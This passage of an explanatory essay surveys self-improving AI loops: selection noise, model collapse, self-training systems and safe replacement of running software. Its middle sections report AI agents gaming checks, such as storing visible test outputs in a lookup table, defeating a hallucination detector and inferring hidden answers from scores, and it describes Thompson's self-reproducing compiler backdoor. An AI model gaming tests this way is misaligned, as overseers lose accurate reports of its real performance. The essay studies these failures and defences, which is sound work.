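The figures in the example resemble those of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which tested its most promising agents on 200 tasks. Luck cannot explain most of its 30-point gain, but a 5-point difference between two of its better agents could easily be noise.

Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its size when the test tasks are fresh:

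overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured gains, and h² is the share of the variance in those gains that comes from real differences. The last term, κ, is how many standard deviations the best candidate lies above the average, which is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen.

For example, suppose the real gains have a standard deviation of 3 points and the test adds noise with a standard deviation of 4 points. The measured gains then have a standard deviation of 5 points, and h², the share of their variance that is real, is 9 ÷ 25, or 0.36. The best of four candidates will score about 5.2 points higher than the average one, but only 1.9 points of that will be real. A test with four times as many tasks would halve the noise and cut the part due to noise from 3.3 points to 1.1.

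Hu and Tang then ran real loops, in which small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for work such as classifying questions and solving school mathematics problems. Each round produced four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instructions. The researchers scored the results on 600 held-out tasks. When the loop chose between rewrites on 16 tasks, its final score was 13 to 20 points too high. With 256 tasks, it was 1 to 5 points too high. When the models sorted bank customers' queries, the loops that used 16 tasks recorded a gain of 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6.

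Over whole runs, none of three stricter acceptance rules reliably beat the simple rule of keeping whatever scored best. One required a statistically significant gain, another used a threshold set from pilot runs, and the third chose a winner on half the tasks and confirmed it on the other half. One possible reason is that a winner with a lucky score is hard for later candidates to beat, so the simple rule becomes strict by itself. The experiments didn't isolate this mechanism, and they covered short instructions rather than coding agents.

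### Scores without the work

Luck tends to disappear in a retest. Reward hacking can survive one, because the same trick works on every task with the same weakness.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write whole programs, such as databases and compilers, and gave them a visible set of tests. A hidden set checked whether the same features worked together. In one run, OpenAI's agent Codex had to write a compiler for the programming language C. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. This program passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

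Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The loop selected the lookup table instead because it scored higher on the visible tests. In a loop that builds on its highest-scoring version, all later work would start from the lookup table.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately, so each passed its own test but the features failed when combined. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones.

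*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier study by the same team, measured how often agents improved the score they could see but not a hidden one, which it counted as reward hacking. The study appeared at a workshop of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Agents had 100 steps to improve a program. In 43 tasks, they sped up small programs for graphics chips, and the hidden test was whether a full AI model then trained faster. In ten others, they wrote programs for optimisation contests, and the hidden test used many more cases.

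| Model | Graphics-chip programs | Optimisation contests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

These rates measure how often the visible score was misleading, but they overstate how often the agents cheated. A chip program might really run faster but account for too little of the training time to matter. In the contests, a program could fit the visible cases too closely without any cheating. The agents were also improving other programs, not themselves, so the study concerns the propose-and-test loop in general.

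Its most important result for self-improvement is that the problem grew with the length of the search. On the chip programs, the share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. The easy, genuine gains apparently came early, and later steps mostly raised only the visible score.

The researchers also asked the agents to review their own work for signs of reward hacking. On the chip programs, the rate of reward hacking fell from 78.5 to 61.5 per cent when each step had a 15 per cent chance of triggering a review, but it did not fall with a 10 or 20 per cent chance. There is no obvious reason why only the middle setting should work, so part of that fall may be luck. A review after every new best score cut the rate to 59.1 per cent on the chip programs but raised it from 44.1 to 64.8 per cent in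 the contests.

Zhang and colleagues found a clearer case of cheating when they used their Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce hallucination, in which a model presents invented information as fact. One version scored highly without solving the problem, by defeating the check meant to detect hallucination. This happened more often when the agents could see how the check worked. EURISKO's H59 had succeeded in much the same way four decades earlier. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive records every edit, so people can trace such a change, but only if they suspect that something is wrong.

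### Anthropic's automated researchers

In an Anthropic experiment from April 2026, AI agents made real progress on an open research problem but also engaged in reward hacking. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked the agents to work out how to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. The problem stands in for the future task of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people.

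The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

gap recovered = (new result − weak model's result) ÷ (result with correct labels − weak model's result)

If the weak model were right 60 per cent of the time and the strong model trained on correct labels were right 80 per cent of the time, a method that reached 70 per cent would recover half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 per cent. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97 per cent in five days, for about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because they worked for 800 hours in total and could invent new methods.

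The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so they did not need the weak model. On coding problems, they ran the programs to find out which ones worked. Some agents worked out hidden answers from small changes in their scores. Others trained the same model from many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next model.

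These tricks were possible partly because the agents could submit results for scoring without limit. A limit on submissions stopped the cheating only when it was set at about ten in hundreds of hours of work. With a more practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and found the same tricks.

Wen and colleagues used conversation data for the main result because it was harder to cheat on than mathematics or code. They then tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and code. The best method worked on both, while the other worked only on mathematics. They also took a method that had recovered 78 per cent of the gap on small models and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that they adapted the method poorly, and they did not try the 97 per cent method at that scale.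 The result is weak evidence that the agents' ideas fail on large models, but it shows that a method can score well on small models without clearly improving a large one.

### Tests the tool cannot see or edit

A tool that writes its own tests can raise its score, even unintentionally, by writing easier ones. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven models write programs to play Atari games, along with tests for those programs. After ten rounds on each of five games, all 35 programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests, but 15 of them played worse than random moves.

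Their remedy is a hidden audit that compares each new program with the current one. The agent cannot see or edit the audit and learns only whether the new program passed. If the new program is clearly worse, the loop restores both the old program and its tests. The table shows average final scores over three runs of the game Breakout, where the human reference score is 30.5.

| Model | No audit | Hidden audit, pass or fail only | Hidden audit, scores revealed |
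|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.9 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 19.1 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 15.2 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |

Revealing the audit scores never helped and sometimes removed most of the benefit. But results varied a lot between runs, and the audited loops may have tried more programs. In a smaller comparison with equal numbers of attempts, the average score was 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 when the loop used the agent's own tests to decide when to restore the old version, and 15.4 with the audit. Most of the benefit in that comparison therefore came from rollback rather than from keeping the audit secret.

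The audit could also be wrong. In one run, the loop accepted a program that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the real score from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later candidates because none came close to that program's audit score.

A hidden test becomes less reliable as it is reused. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a hidden audit that a loop uses repeatedly still needs an argument for why its results remain valid. Each pass-or-fail answer can give the loop some information about the test. Ten answers have 1,024 possible sequences, so they can lead the loop to at most 1,024 different final versions. If the audit has 200 tasks and the loop ends with the luckiest of those versions, its score could be up to about 13 percentage points too high on average. After 40 answers, the limit is about 26 points. The error should be much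 smaller in real loops, but keeping the test hidden is not enough to guarantee that.

A held-out gate, which accepts a change only if it helps on separate tasks, can also make less difference to performance than to the reported score. In *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026) let an agent rewrite its own strategy notes for text-based household tasks. Without the gate, it scored 100 per cent on the tasks used for selection and 66.7 per cent on new ones. With the gate, it scored practically the same on new ones, at 67.3 per cent. The gate was more useful on an online shopping benchmark, where every rewrite lowered the held-out score and the loop therefore kept the original agent.

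### Fresh tasks and different kinds of measure

The simplest protection against lucky scores is a set of tasks that the loop has never used to select versions. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 such tasks, at a tenth of the loop's testing budget. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many real gains, so a loop that makes small improvements would need several hundred tasks to measure them. The tasks stop protecting against lucky scores once the loop starts using them to select versions.

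New tasks from a similar source may not expose a shortcut. In Anthropic's experiment, methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on the tests with different, often harder questions. Wen and colleagues recommend trying the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

The kind of test matters as well as the number. Under continuous human supervision, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler that passed a standard suite of more than 900 test programs. Zhao and colleagues tested the compiler and found that it handled valid programs well but accepted many invalid ones that it should have rejected. The standard suite contained only valid programs, so thousands more tests of the same type would not have revealed the fault.

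Showing the agent a wider range of tests does not reliably solve the problem either. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, the gap between results on visible and hidden tests shrank from 35 points to 9 on a database task. But on the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, apparently because the agent struggled to satisfy so many tests at once.

Several measures are harder to cheat than one if they have different weaknesses. A bad change with a 20 per cent chance of passing each of two independent checks has a 4 per cent chance of passing both. If both checks miss the same bad changes, the chance stays at 20 per cent. Two AI judges based on the same model may therefore add little protection, whereas a speed test and a full training run can fail in different ways. The fall in reward hacking that Srikanth and colleagues saw with AIDE² also came from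 a loop that selected agents by a grade the agents could not see.

### Evaluators that improve with the tool

A fixed test becomes less useful as the tool approaches a perfect score. In the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*, Alex Iacob calls such a test "a ceiling the agent cannot climb past". An evaluator that improved with the tool could raise the ceiling, but the tool might also capture the evaluator, which would then approve whatever the tool produced.

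Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, try to prevent this by changing the evaluator only at set points:

1. During each phase, one frozen evaluator grades all the agents.
2. Meanwhile, the loop develops rival evaluators and scores them on a fixed set of trusted answers, such as human grades.
3. At the end of the phase, a rival replaces the evaluator only if it does better on the trusted answers.
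4. The loop then deletes every grade that depended on the old evaluator.

Without the last step, an agent could keep a high rank because a more lenient evaluator had once liked its work.

The best evidence for letting the evaluator change comes from coding, where ordinary tests can check the result. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the best agent from a loop with a changing evaluator solved 82.1 per cent of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0 per cent for a loop with a fixed one. The changing evaluator was a code reviewer, used alongside the tests.

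The results are less certain where no such tests exist. In research writing, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5 per cent of papers from the new loop's best writer and 21.8 per cent from the older loop's. One of the four reviewers came from the new loop, and no humans reviewed the papers. In mathematics, the new loop's best proof-writer averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by people. Without the grader that the new loop had developed, the scores were 4.03 and 4.08, so the apparent lead depended on that grader. These differences in score are all small enough to be due to chance.

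Iacob and colleagues found and reduced one form of capture. A reviewer from the older loop accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. The researchers collected AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates and still agreed with the trusted answers 80 per cent of the time. This correction is valid only if the old reviewer was wrong to accept those papers. It would penalise AI systems if they began to write better papers than people.

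The loop also depends on trusted answers. It reuses them every time it changes evaluator, so they can become less reliable, as any reused test can. Iacob and colleagues show that if each evaluator's measured accuracy is within η of its true accuracy, a replacement can be at most 2η less accurate than the old evaluator. With an error of 3 points, a new evaluator could be 6 points less accurate and still be chosen. An evaluator can therefore improve along with the tool as long as people keep supplying trusted answers about the kind of work the tool now produces. Human decisions about papers written by people may be a poor guide to papers that an AI system writes after hundreds of rounds. Iacob and colleagues describe their work as preliminary.

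### Evidence that a test is still valid

To find out whether a test is still trustworthy after many rounds of optimisation, researchers could set aside several groups of tasks before the loop starts. They would run the first and current versions of the tool on a new group after, say, 10, 50, 100, 200 and 400 rounds. They would keep the results out of the loop and use each group only once.

If the loop's own test is still valid, the gain on it will match the gain on the unopened tasks each time, within the margin of error. A growing difference between the two gains would be a warning, even if both scores were still rising. Each group of unopened tasks would have to be fairly large. If the two versions of the tool get different results on a fifth of the tasks, a group of 400 measures the gain to within about 4.4 points, and a group of 2,000 to within about 2.

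The test must also rank the best versions correctly. A test weakened by optimisation may still separate working agents from broken ones, which keeps its overall correlation with real performance high, even though it ranks the leading versions no better than chance. Researchers should therefore check separately whether its ranking of the top few versions matches their real performance.

Matching scores would rule out luck but not a shortcut that works on both sets of tasks. To detect shortcuts, researchers could also measure something different, such as the share of the agent's patches that developers still use a month later. They could also plant versions known to cheat and check that the test rejects them as reliably in round 400 as in round 10. A test that passed all these checks would be valid for that loop and improver. A more capable improver might find a weakness the old one missed,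 so researchers would have to repeat the checks whenever the underlying model changed.

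## What happens when a tool is trained on its own output

Developers can also use a test that reliably separates good programs from bad ones to choose training data. A model writes many solutions, and developers train the next model on those that pass. Most of the self-editing agents described so far changed their scaffolds but not their weights. Changes to the weights can affect everything the model does, and nobody can read them line by line.

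In some loops the model also generates the tasks and grades its own answers, so its mistakes can become the next model's training data. Whether those mistakes build up depends largely on whether the loop keeps the older data and how it selects new data.

### Model collapse in the simplest case

Model collapse is the gradual loss of accuracy and variety in models that learn from earlier models' output. It happens even when each model is just a bell curve (a normal distribution) fitted to 100 samples drawn from the previous one, with all earlier samples discarded.

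The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, sets the new variance (a measure of spread) to the average squared distance between the samples and their own mean. That mean lies in the middle of those particular samples, so they are slightly closer to it than to the true mean. With n samples:

expected new variance = old variance × (n − 1) ÷ n

For 100 samples, the expected variance falls by 1 per cent a round. After 100 rounds, the share left is:

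0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Half of all runs end with less than about 13 per cent of the original variance. The average is higher, at 37 per cent, because a few runs happen to keep much more.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the average of the variance estimate, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability one. Random errors multiply from round to round, so a 10 per cent rise followed by a 10 per cent fall leaves the variance at 99 per cent of its starting value.

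Larger samples slow the process. With 10,000 samples a round, the same expected decline takes 10,000 rounds. Rare patterns can disappear much sooner. Suppose one program in 1,000 handles an error in an unusual but correct way. A sample of 1,000 programs has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such program, and a model that exactly copied the sample's frequencies would never write one again.

### Replacing the data or keeping it

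Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125m. They trained it on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process for several generations. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Training on the Wikipedia text cut perplexity from 115 to 34. When each generation's output replaced the original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When they kept a random tenth of the original data in each round, performance declined only slightly.

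The paper called the process inevitable, but its main experiment discarded all the real data and generated text with a method that favours the most probable continuations. That method probably reduced variety faster than ordinary sampling would. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites work in which code models also degraded under recursive self-training.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that collapse no longer occurred when synthetic data accumulated alongside the real data instead of replacing it. The bell curve example shows why. If the loop keeps every batch, the tenth batch makes up a tenth of the pool, so it adds only a hundredth of the squared error to the fitted mean that it would if it replaced the earlier data. The total over all rounds is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64 times the squared error of the first fit. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) prove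 in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* that the expected variance in this example never falls below 98 per cent of the original.

Whether this counts as avoiding collapse depends on the definition. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be with the same amount of real data. After 100 rounds, the pool in the example holds 10,000 samples, but the squared error of its mean is about 160 times what 10,000 real samples would give. Keeping the old data prevents the damage from growing, but the extra samples add no knowledge.

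Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly refined these conditions. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves a similar contrast for linear regression, where the error grows without limit if new data replace the old and collapse almost surely does not occur if they accumulate. Turgeman and Tirer study a pool that keeps growing with a mixture of real and synthetic data that nobody can tell apart, much like text from the web. The model converges on the truth exactly when this sum grows without limit:

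sum over all rounds of (real share of the new batch × new batch's share of the pool)

With batches of equal size, any fixed share of real data, even 1 per cent, is enough for convergence, but it can be very slow. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the error falls about as fast as it would with real data alone. If 90 per cent is synthetic, halving the squared error of the mean eventually takes about 32 times as much data, instead of twice as much.

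However, Zhang and colleagues' paper on introspection cites a 2024 finding that even a tiny fraction of polluted data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work showing that accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions, and that biased selection can speed up collapse. The selection result is the most relevant to development tools, because their developers rarely train on unselected output.

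### What a check adds

Suppose a model answers 30 per cent of questions correctly. A check accepts some of its answers, and the next model learns from those. If p is the share of answers that are right, and the check accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, then:

share right after selection = pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b)

With some invented figures for the checks, the formula gives:

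| Check | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share right after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable test | 90% | 10% | 79% |
| Lenient judge | 90% | 80% | 33% |
| Judge that shares the model's misconceptions | 60% | 80% | 24% |

A reliable test adds new information to the loop. For example, running a program shows what it does, which the model may not have been able to predict. A model's assessment of its own answer comes from the same weights as the answer, so the flaw that caused a mistake may also keep the model from detecting it. Self-assessment can still help when checking an answer is easier than producing one, because the next model can be trained on correct answers that the current model can recognise but seldom produces.

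Song, Zhang and colleagues measured how often this works in *Mind the Gap* (2024). Their generation-verification gap is the accuracy of a model's answers after selection minus their accuracy before it. In the table above, the gap would be 49 points for the reliable test and minus 6 for the worst judge. It sets the possible gain from a round of self-training if the model's answers vary and the next model learns the selected ones faithfully.

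In one experiment, researchers sampled 128 answers to each question from language models, then had the models judge the answers. On trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model was right 41 per cent of the time, and using its judgements to select answers changed that by less than a percentage point. A model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise the right answer either. On small sudoku puzzles, selection raised the same model's accuracy from 9 to 26 per cent. Smaller models gained nothing, even though checking a sudoku takes only a few simple rules.

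Repeating the process on school mathematics problems brought the gap close to zero within two or three rounds, for models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. The answers also became less varied. The 7-billion-parameter model became more likely to solve a problem in a single attempt, but less likely to produce at least one correct answer in a large number of attempts. The models may have been rejecting answers that were rare but right. Song and colleagues also found that a fixed judge becomes less useful as the model it judges improves, because the remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

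Those models are old, and today's are much better at judging output, so newer loops may take longer to stall. Better judgement would not help with facts missing from the model's training data.

### R-Zero and its self-made labels

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-training system that starts with two copies of one model and no tasks or answers from outside. One copy, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and the other, the Solver, answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, whether or not it is right. The Challenger's reward is highest when half the Solver's answers match the label, because such questions are at the edge of the Solver's ability. The Solver then trains on questions for which three to seven of its ten answers matched the label.

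The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model that started with an average score of about 42.6 on mathematics benchmarks. In the second version, a single model played both roles.

| Round | Score, two models | Correct labels | Score, one model | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
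| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

Most of the gain came in the first round. The labels got worse because the Challenger wrote harder questions, as intended, and a majority vote is less reliable on those. A separate check, which treated GPT-4o's answers as correct, put label accuracy at 79, 69 and 63 per cent over the first three rounds. The exact error rate is therefore uncertain, but the decline is clear. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar fall, from 72 to 61 per cent, in VisPlay, which trains on images.

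Wrong labels do not fully explain the later decline. The 4-billion-parameter model still improved in round three with half its labels wrong, while a 0.6-billion-parameter model got worse after the first round, when 71 per cent of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues suspect a form of model collapse. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of it in a run of R-Zero. A measure of the variety of the questions fell from 35 to below 20 in 50 training steps. The questions then became much longer, which made them harder without requiring deeper reasoning.

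### SEAL

SEAL, described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), trains a model to write better training material for itself. The researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter model short passages and had it write down what each one implied. The model trained on these notes and then answered questions about each passage without seeing it. SEAL then kept the notes that led to the best answers and trained the model to write more notes like them.

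Training on the passage alone gave 33.5 per cent accuracy. Adding the model's first notes raised this to 39.7 per cent. After two rounds of learning to write notes, the model produced notes that raised accuracy to 47.0 per cent, compared with 46.3 per cent for notes from the much larger GPT-4.1. This is direct evidence that a model can become better at improving itself, since it had learned to prepare better updates for its own training. However, further rounds soon brought diminishing returns.

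SEAL depends on people for the questions and correct answers used as its check, which came with the passages. It also depends on them for the procedure that updates its weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that SEAL can choose its training data and settings but not this procedure. The updates also interfered with one another, and the model's accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell as it learned new ones.

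### SIA

A system can also change its scaffold and its weights in the same loop. In *SIA*, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 improve an agent based on an open model, gpt-oss-120b. After each run, Claude either rewrote the agent's scaffold or chose a method for training its weights. On all three tasks, Claude began with the scaffold and turned to training when progress stalled.

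| Task | First version | Best with scaffold changes | After training too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying Chinese criminal charges | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Speeding up a graphics-chip program (run time, lower is better) | about 14,300 µs | 12,483 µs | 1,017 µs |
| Removing noise from genetic data (score out of 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

These results fit the idea that training can improve performance further after scaffold changes stop helping. But training always came after the scaffold changes and used extra computing power, so the comparison does not show what the same effort would have achieved on the scaffold. In the genetic task, the improvement came from two lines of code that rounded the results to whole numbers and removed negative ones. A scaffold could easily have included those lines, but Claude had not found that change.

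The legal result is weaker than it looks. The training reward came from running the agent's programs on the test cases, so the 70.1 per cent is not a held-out score. Hebbar and colleagues also warn that a scaffold and weights optimised against the same fixed check could adapt to each other's quirks and fail when either changes. The loop did not become recursive either, because Claude stayed the same throughout.

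### When the loop gains, stalls or decays

Self-training keeps working as long as something outside the model corrects it, and even a little correction can help substantially. Yu and colleagues supplemented R-Zero with small samples from a collection of 232,000 human-written examples. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 53.7 over nine benchmarks with plain R-Zero, 55.1 with 1 per cent of the collection added and 56.7 with 5 per cent. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model that started from a small set of easy questions with correct answers produced better labels over three rounds, even as the questions got harder.

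The same comparison suggests that varied material matters as well as correct labels. Absolute Zero, which checks its answers by running code but trains on narrow tasks, scored 52.8, slightly below R-Zero. SPICE, which takes questions and answers from a large collection of documents, scored 55.4. Both figures came from another paper, so small differences mean little.

A loop stalls when the model has learned what it can from its tasks and the check on its output. *RemoteZero* (2026) describes a model that trained itself to reason about images of the Earth. Its test accuracy rose from 63.2 to 71.3 per cent over six rounds and then began to level off. When the researchers doubled the data for each new version, the model kept improving. Such stalls are fairly harmless, because the model keeps its gains and new tasks can restart progress.

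Decay is harder to reverse. It begins when mistaken labels outweigh correct ones, or when a correct but rare approach disappears from both the data and the model. Selection cannot bring that approach back, because the model no longer produces it. Developers would need the original data or an earlier set of weights to recover it, so both are worth keeping.

Coding tools are better placed than most to train on their own output because they can check their answers by running programs, but training on programs that exploit a weak test would teach the model to reward hack. Developers can look for early signs of decay by independently checking a sample of labels in each round and counting how many problems the model solves at least once in, say, 100 attempts. In R-Zero, label accuracy fell by 15 points in the second round, two rounds before the mathematics score began to drop.

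## Replacing a tool while it is in use: the analogy of changing an engine while driving

Developers who keep an earlier set of weights can undo a bad round of training. A bad change to a tool that people are using is harder to undo, especially if the tool is also building its own next version. Engineers often compare this to changing a car's engine while driving.

The analogy fits because a moving car needs the engine that is being replaced. Similarly, a coding agent that breaks its own file editor halfway through rewriting itself can neither finish the job nor undo it. Programmers can still repair an accounting program that breaks during an update, because their tools don't depend on it.

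The analogy is misleading because a car has only one engine, but a developer can copy a program in seconds, change the copy, run both versions on the same requests and switch to the new one once it works. If the new version fails a week later, the old one is still on disk. The Darwin Gödel Machine and similar systems already work on copies, so a bad edit damages only the copy.

Some agents change themselves in the middle of a task. In *Exo* (2026), a running agent can rewrite the code that calls its model and controls how it learns from feedback, then continue the same task. The task's history and the authority to replace the code stay outside that code's control, so a bad rewrite should not be able to erase the record or block its own removal.

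Copying protects only the software, though. It can't recall a sent email or recover a customer's deleted database, and a spare version doesn't help much if nobody can tell which version is faulty. Engineers faced most of these problems long before AI agents existed.

### Compilers that compile themselves

Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles. To build each new version, they need an existing compiler to turn its source code, the text they wrote, into a binary, the instructions that a computer runs. GCC's *Makefile Targets* describes how GCC, a widely used compiler, handles this by building itself three times:

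1. The old compiler compiles the new source code, which produces stage 1.
2. Stage 1 compiles the same source code, which produces stage 2.
3. Stage 2 compiles it again, which produces stage 3.

Stages 2 and 3 should be identical. The old compiler may have turned stage 1 into slow or clumsy instructions, but stages 1 and 2 both follow the new compiler's rules, so they should produce the same binary from the same source. If stages 2 and 3 differ, it normally means that the stage 2 compiler compiled GCC incorrectly, which is a potentially serious bug according to GCC's installation guide.

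This check detects a compiler that changes when it rebuilds itself, but not a fault that reproduces itself exactly, because stages 2 and 3 will both contain the fault. A coding agent could try a looser version of the check by repeating the edit that produced its current version and comparing the two results. A language model's output varies between runs, so the agent would have to compare the results' behaviour instead of their files. An agent that made the same mistake both times would still pass.

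### Trusting trust

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) how to create a fault that reproduces itself and leaves no trace in the source code. He began with a harmless example. In the C language, \v stands for a vertical tab, the character with code number 11. To add \v to a compiler that doesn't support it, a programmer writes the number 11 into the compiler's source code and compiles it. The new compiler supports \v, so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with \v. The number is no longer in the source, but each compiler builds it into the next.

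Thompson used the same method to hide an attack. He added code that made the compiler insert a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. He then added code that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both additions again. After compiling this version once, he could delete both additions from the source. Anyone who later inspected the source would find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the infected compiler would produce another infected compiler. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

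Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, reports that Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. David Wheeler's paper, which he wrote in 2005, develops a defence that uses a second compiler. Suppose someone suspects compiler A and has its source code:

1. An unrelated compiler, T, compiles A's source, which produces compiler X.
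2. X compiles A's source again, which produces compiler Y.
3. A trusted program compares Y with A, bit by bit.

X and A contain different instructions because different compilers built them, but if A matches its source, they should behave the same way. Given A's source, X should therefore produce an exact copy of A. The suspect compiler isn't used to make Y, so any hidden code in A will show up as a difference between Y and A. T can be slow and can even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect this result.

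Wheeler tested the method on tcc, a small C compiler, with GCC as the second compiler. At first, the files did not match, although tcc had passed the simpler test of reproducing itself. One cause was a bug in how tcc handled certain small numbers. When tcc compiled itself, this bug only made some instructions longer than necessary. The other cause was two unused bytes that tcc never set to a fixed value. After Wheeler fixed both problems, the files matched exactly.

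A match shows only that the binary contains nothing that is missing from the source. The source may still be malicious. In a "pop-up" attack, which Wheeler describes, an attacker adds self-reproducing code to one version of the source and removes it from the next, so a reviewer who compares only the first and last versions finds nothing. A self-editing agent might produce hundreds of versions, so its developers would need to check every change or repeat Wheeler's test at every release.

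This defence is hard to apply to AI models. In Roesner and Kohno's experiment, the instruction to skip certificate checks was written in plain text, so a person could have found and deleted it. A flaw in a model's weights is more like Thompson's hidden code, but the weights have no readable source to rebuild them from. Developers could retrain a model from its original data and compare the two versions' behaviour, but this would be expensive, and two training runs rarely produce identical weights.

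### A simple controller in reserve

Factories and aircraft can't always stop for an update. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose researchers had found a way to improve the product. The line manager refused to adopt it because the last change to the control software had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

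Backup computers alone do not solve this problem. Many critical systems run the same program on three computers and follow the majority. If engineers upgrade one computer, the other two outvote it, however good the upgrade is. If they upgrade two, a bug in the new program can determine the system's output. Sha and colleagues call this the "upgrade paradox".

Their solution, the Simplex architecture, does not require the controllers to agree. Each controller can act differently as long as it stays within set safety limits. A new, complex controller runs the machine while a simple, trusted one stands ready to take over if the new one breaks the limits. The system replaces a component in four steps:

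1. It starts the new component beside the old one.
2. It gives the new component live input and monitors its output without using it.
3. It waits for the output to become stable.
4. It turns off the old component's output and turns on the new one's.

If several components change together and one fails to switch over, the system can return to the old set. To demonstrate the architecture, Sha and colleagues had a computer balance an upside-down pendulum and invited the audience to add any bugs they liked to the control software while it was running. They report that the changes could improve the control but not make it worse.

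Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with two sorting programs, a slow one that engineers have proved correct and a fast one that is unproven. The system lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, remove or alter items, and then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct, whoever or whatever wrote the fast program.

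Sorting is an easy case because a program can check the answer before anyone uses it. An aircraft's controller has to act before anyone knows the outcome, so the Boeing 777 has two controllers, a sophisticated one for normal use and a simpler one based on the control rules of the older 747. The sophisticated controller should keep the plane in conditions that the simpler one could also handle, because otherwise switching to the backup might come too late.

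A coding agent could follow a similar rule and take only actions that its predecessor or a backup system can reverse. For example, it could edit files that have a saved history, but not delete the only copy of a database. This boundary is harder to draw for an agent than for a pendulum, because engineers can calculate how far a pendulum can tilt before it falls. They have no comparable formula for what an agent might do on a company's computers, so people have to identify the irreversible actions themselves.

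### Old scores after the rules change

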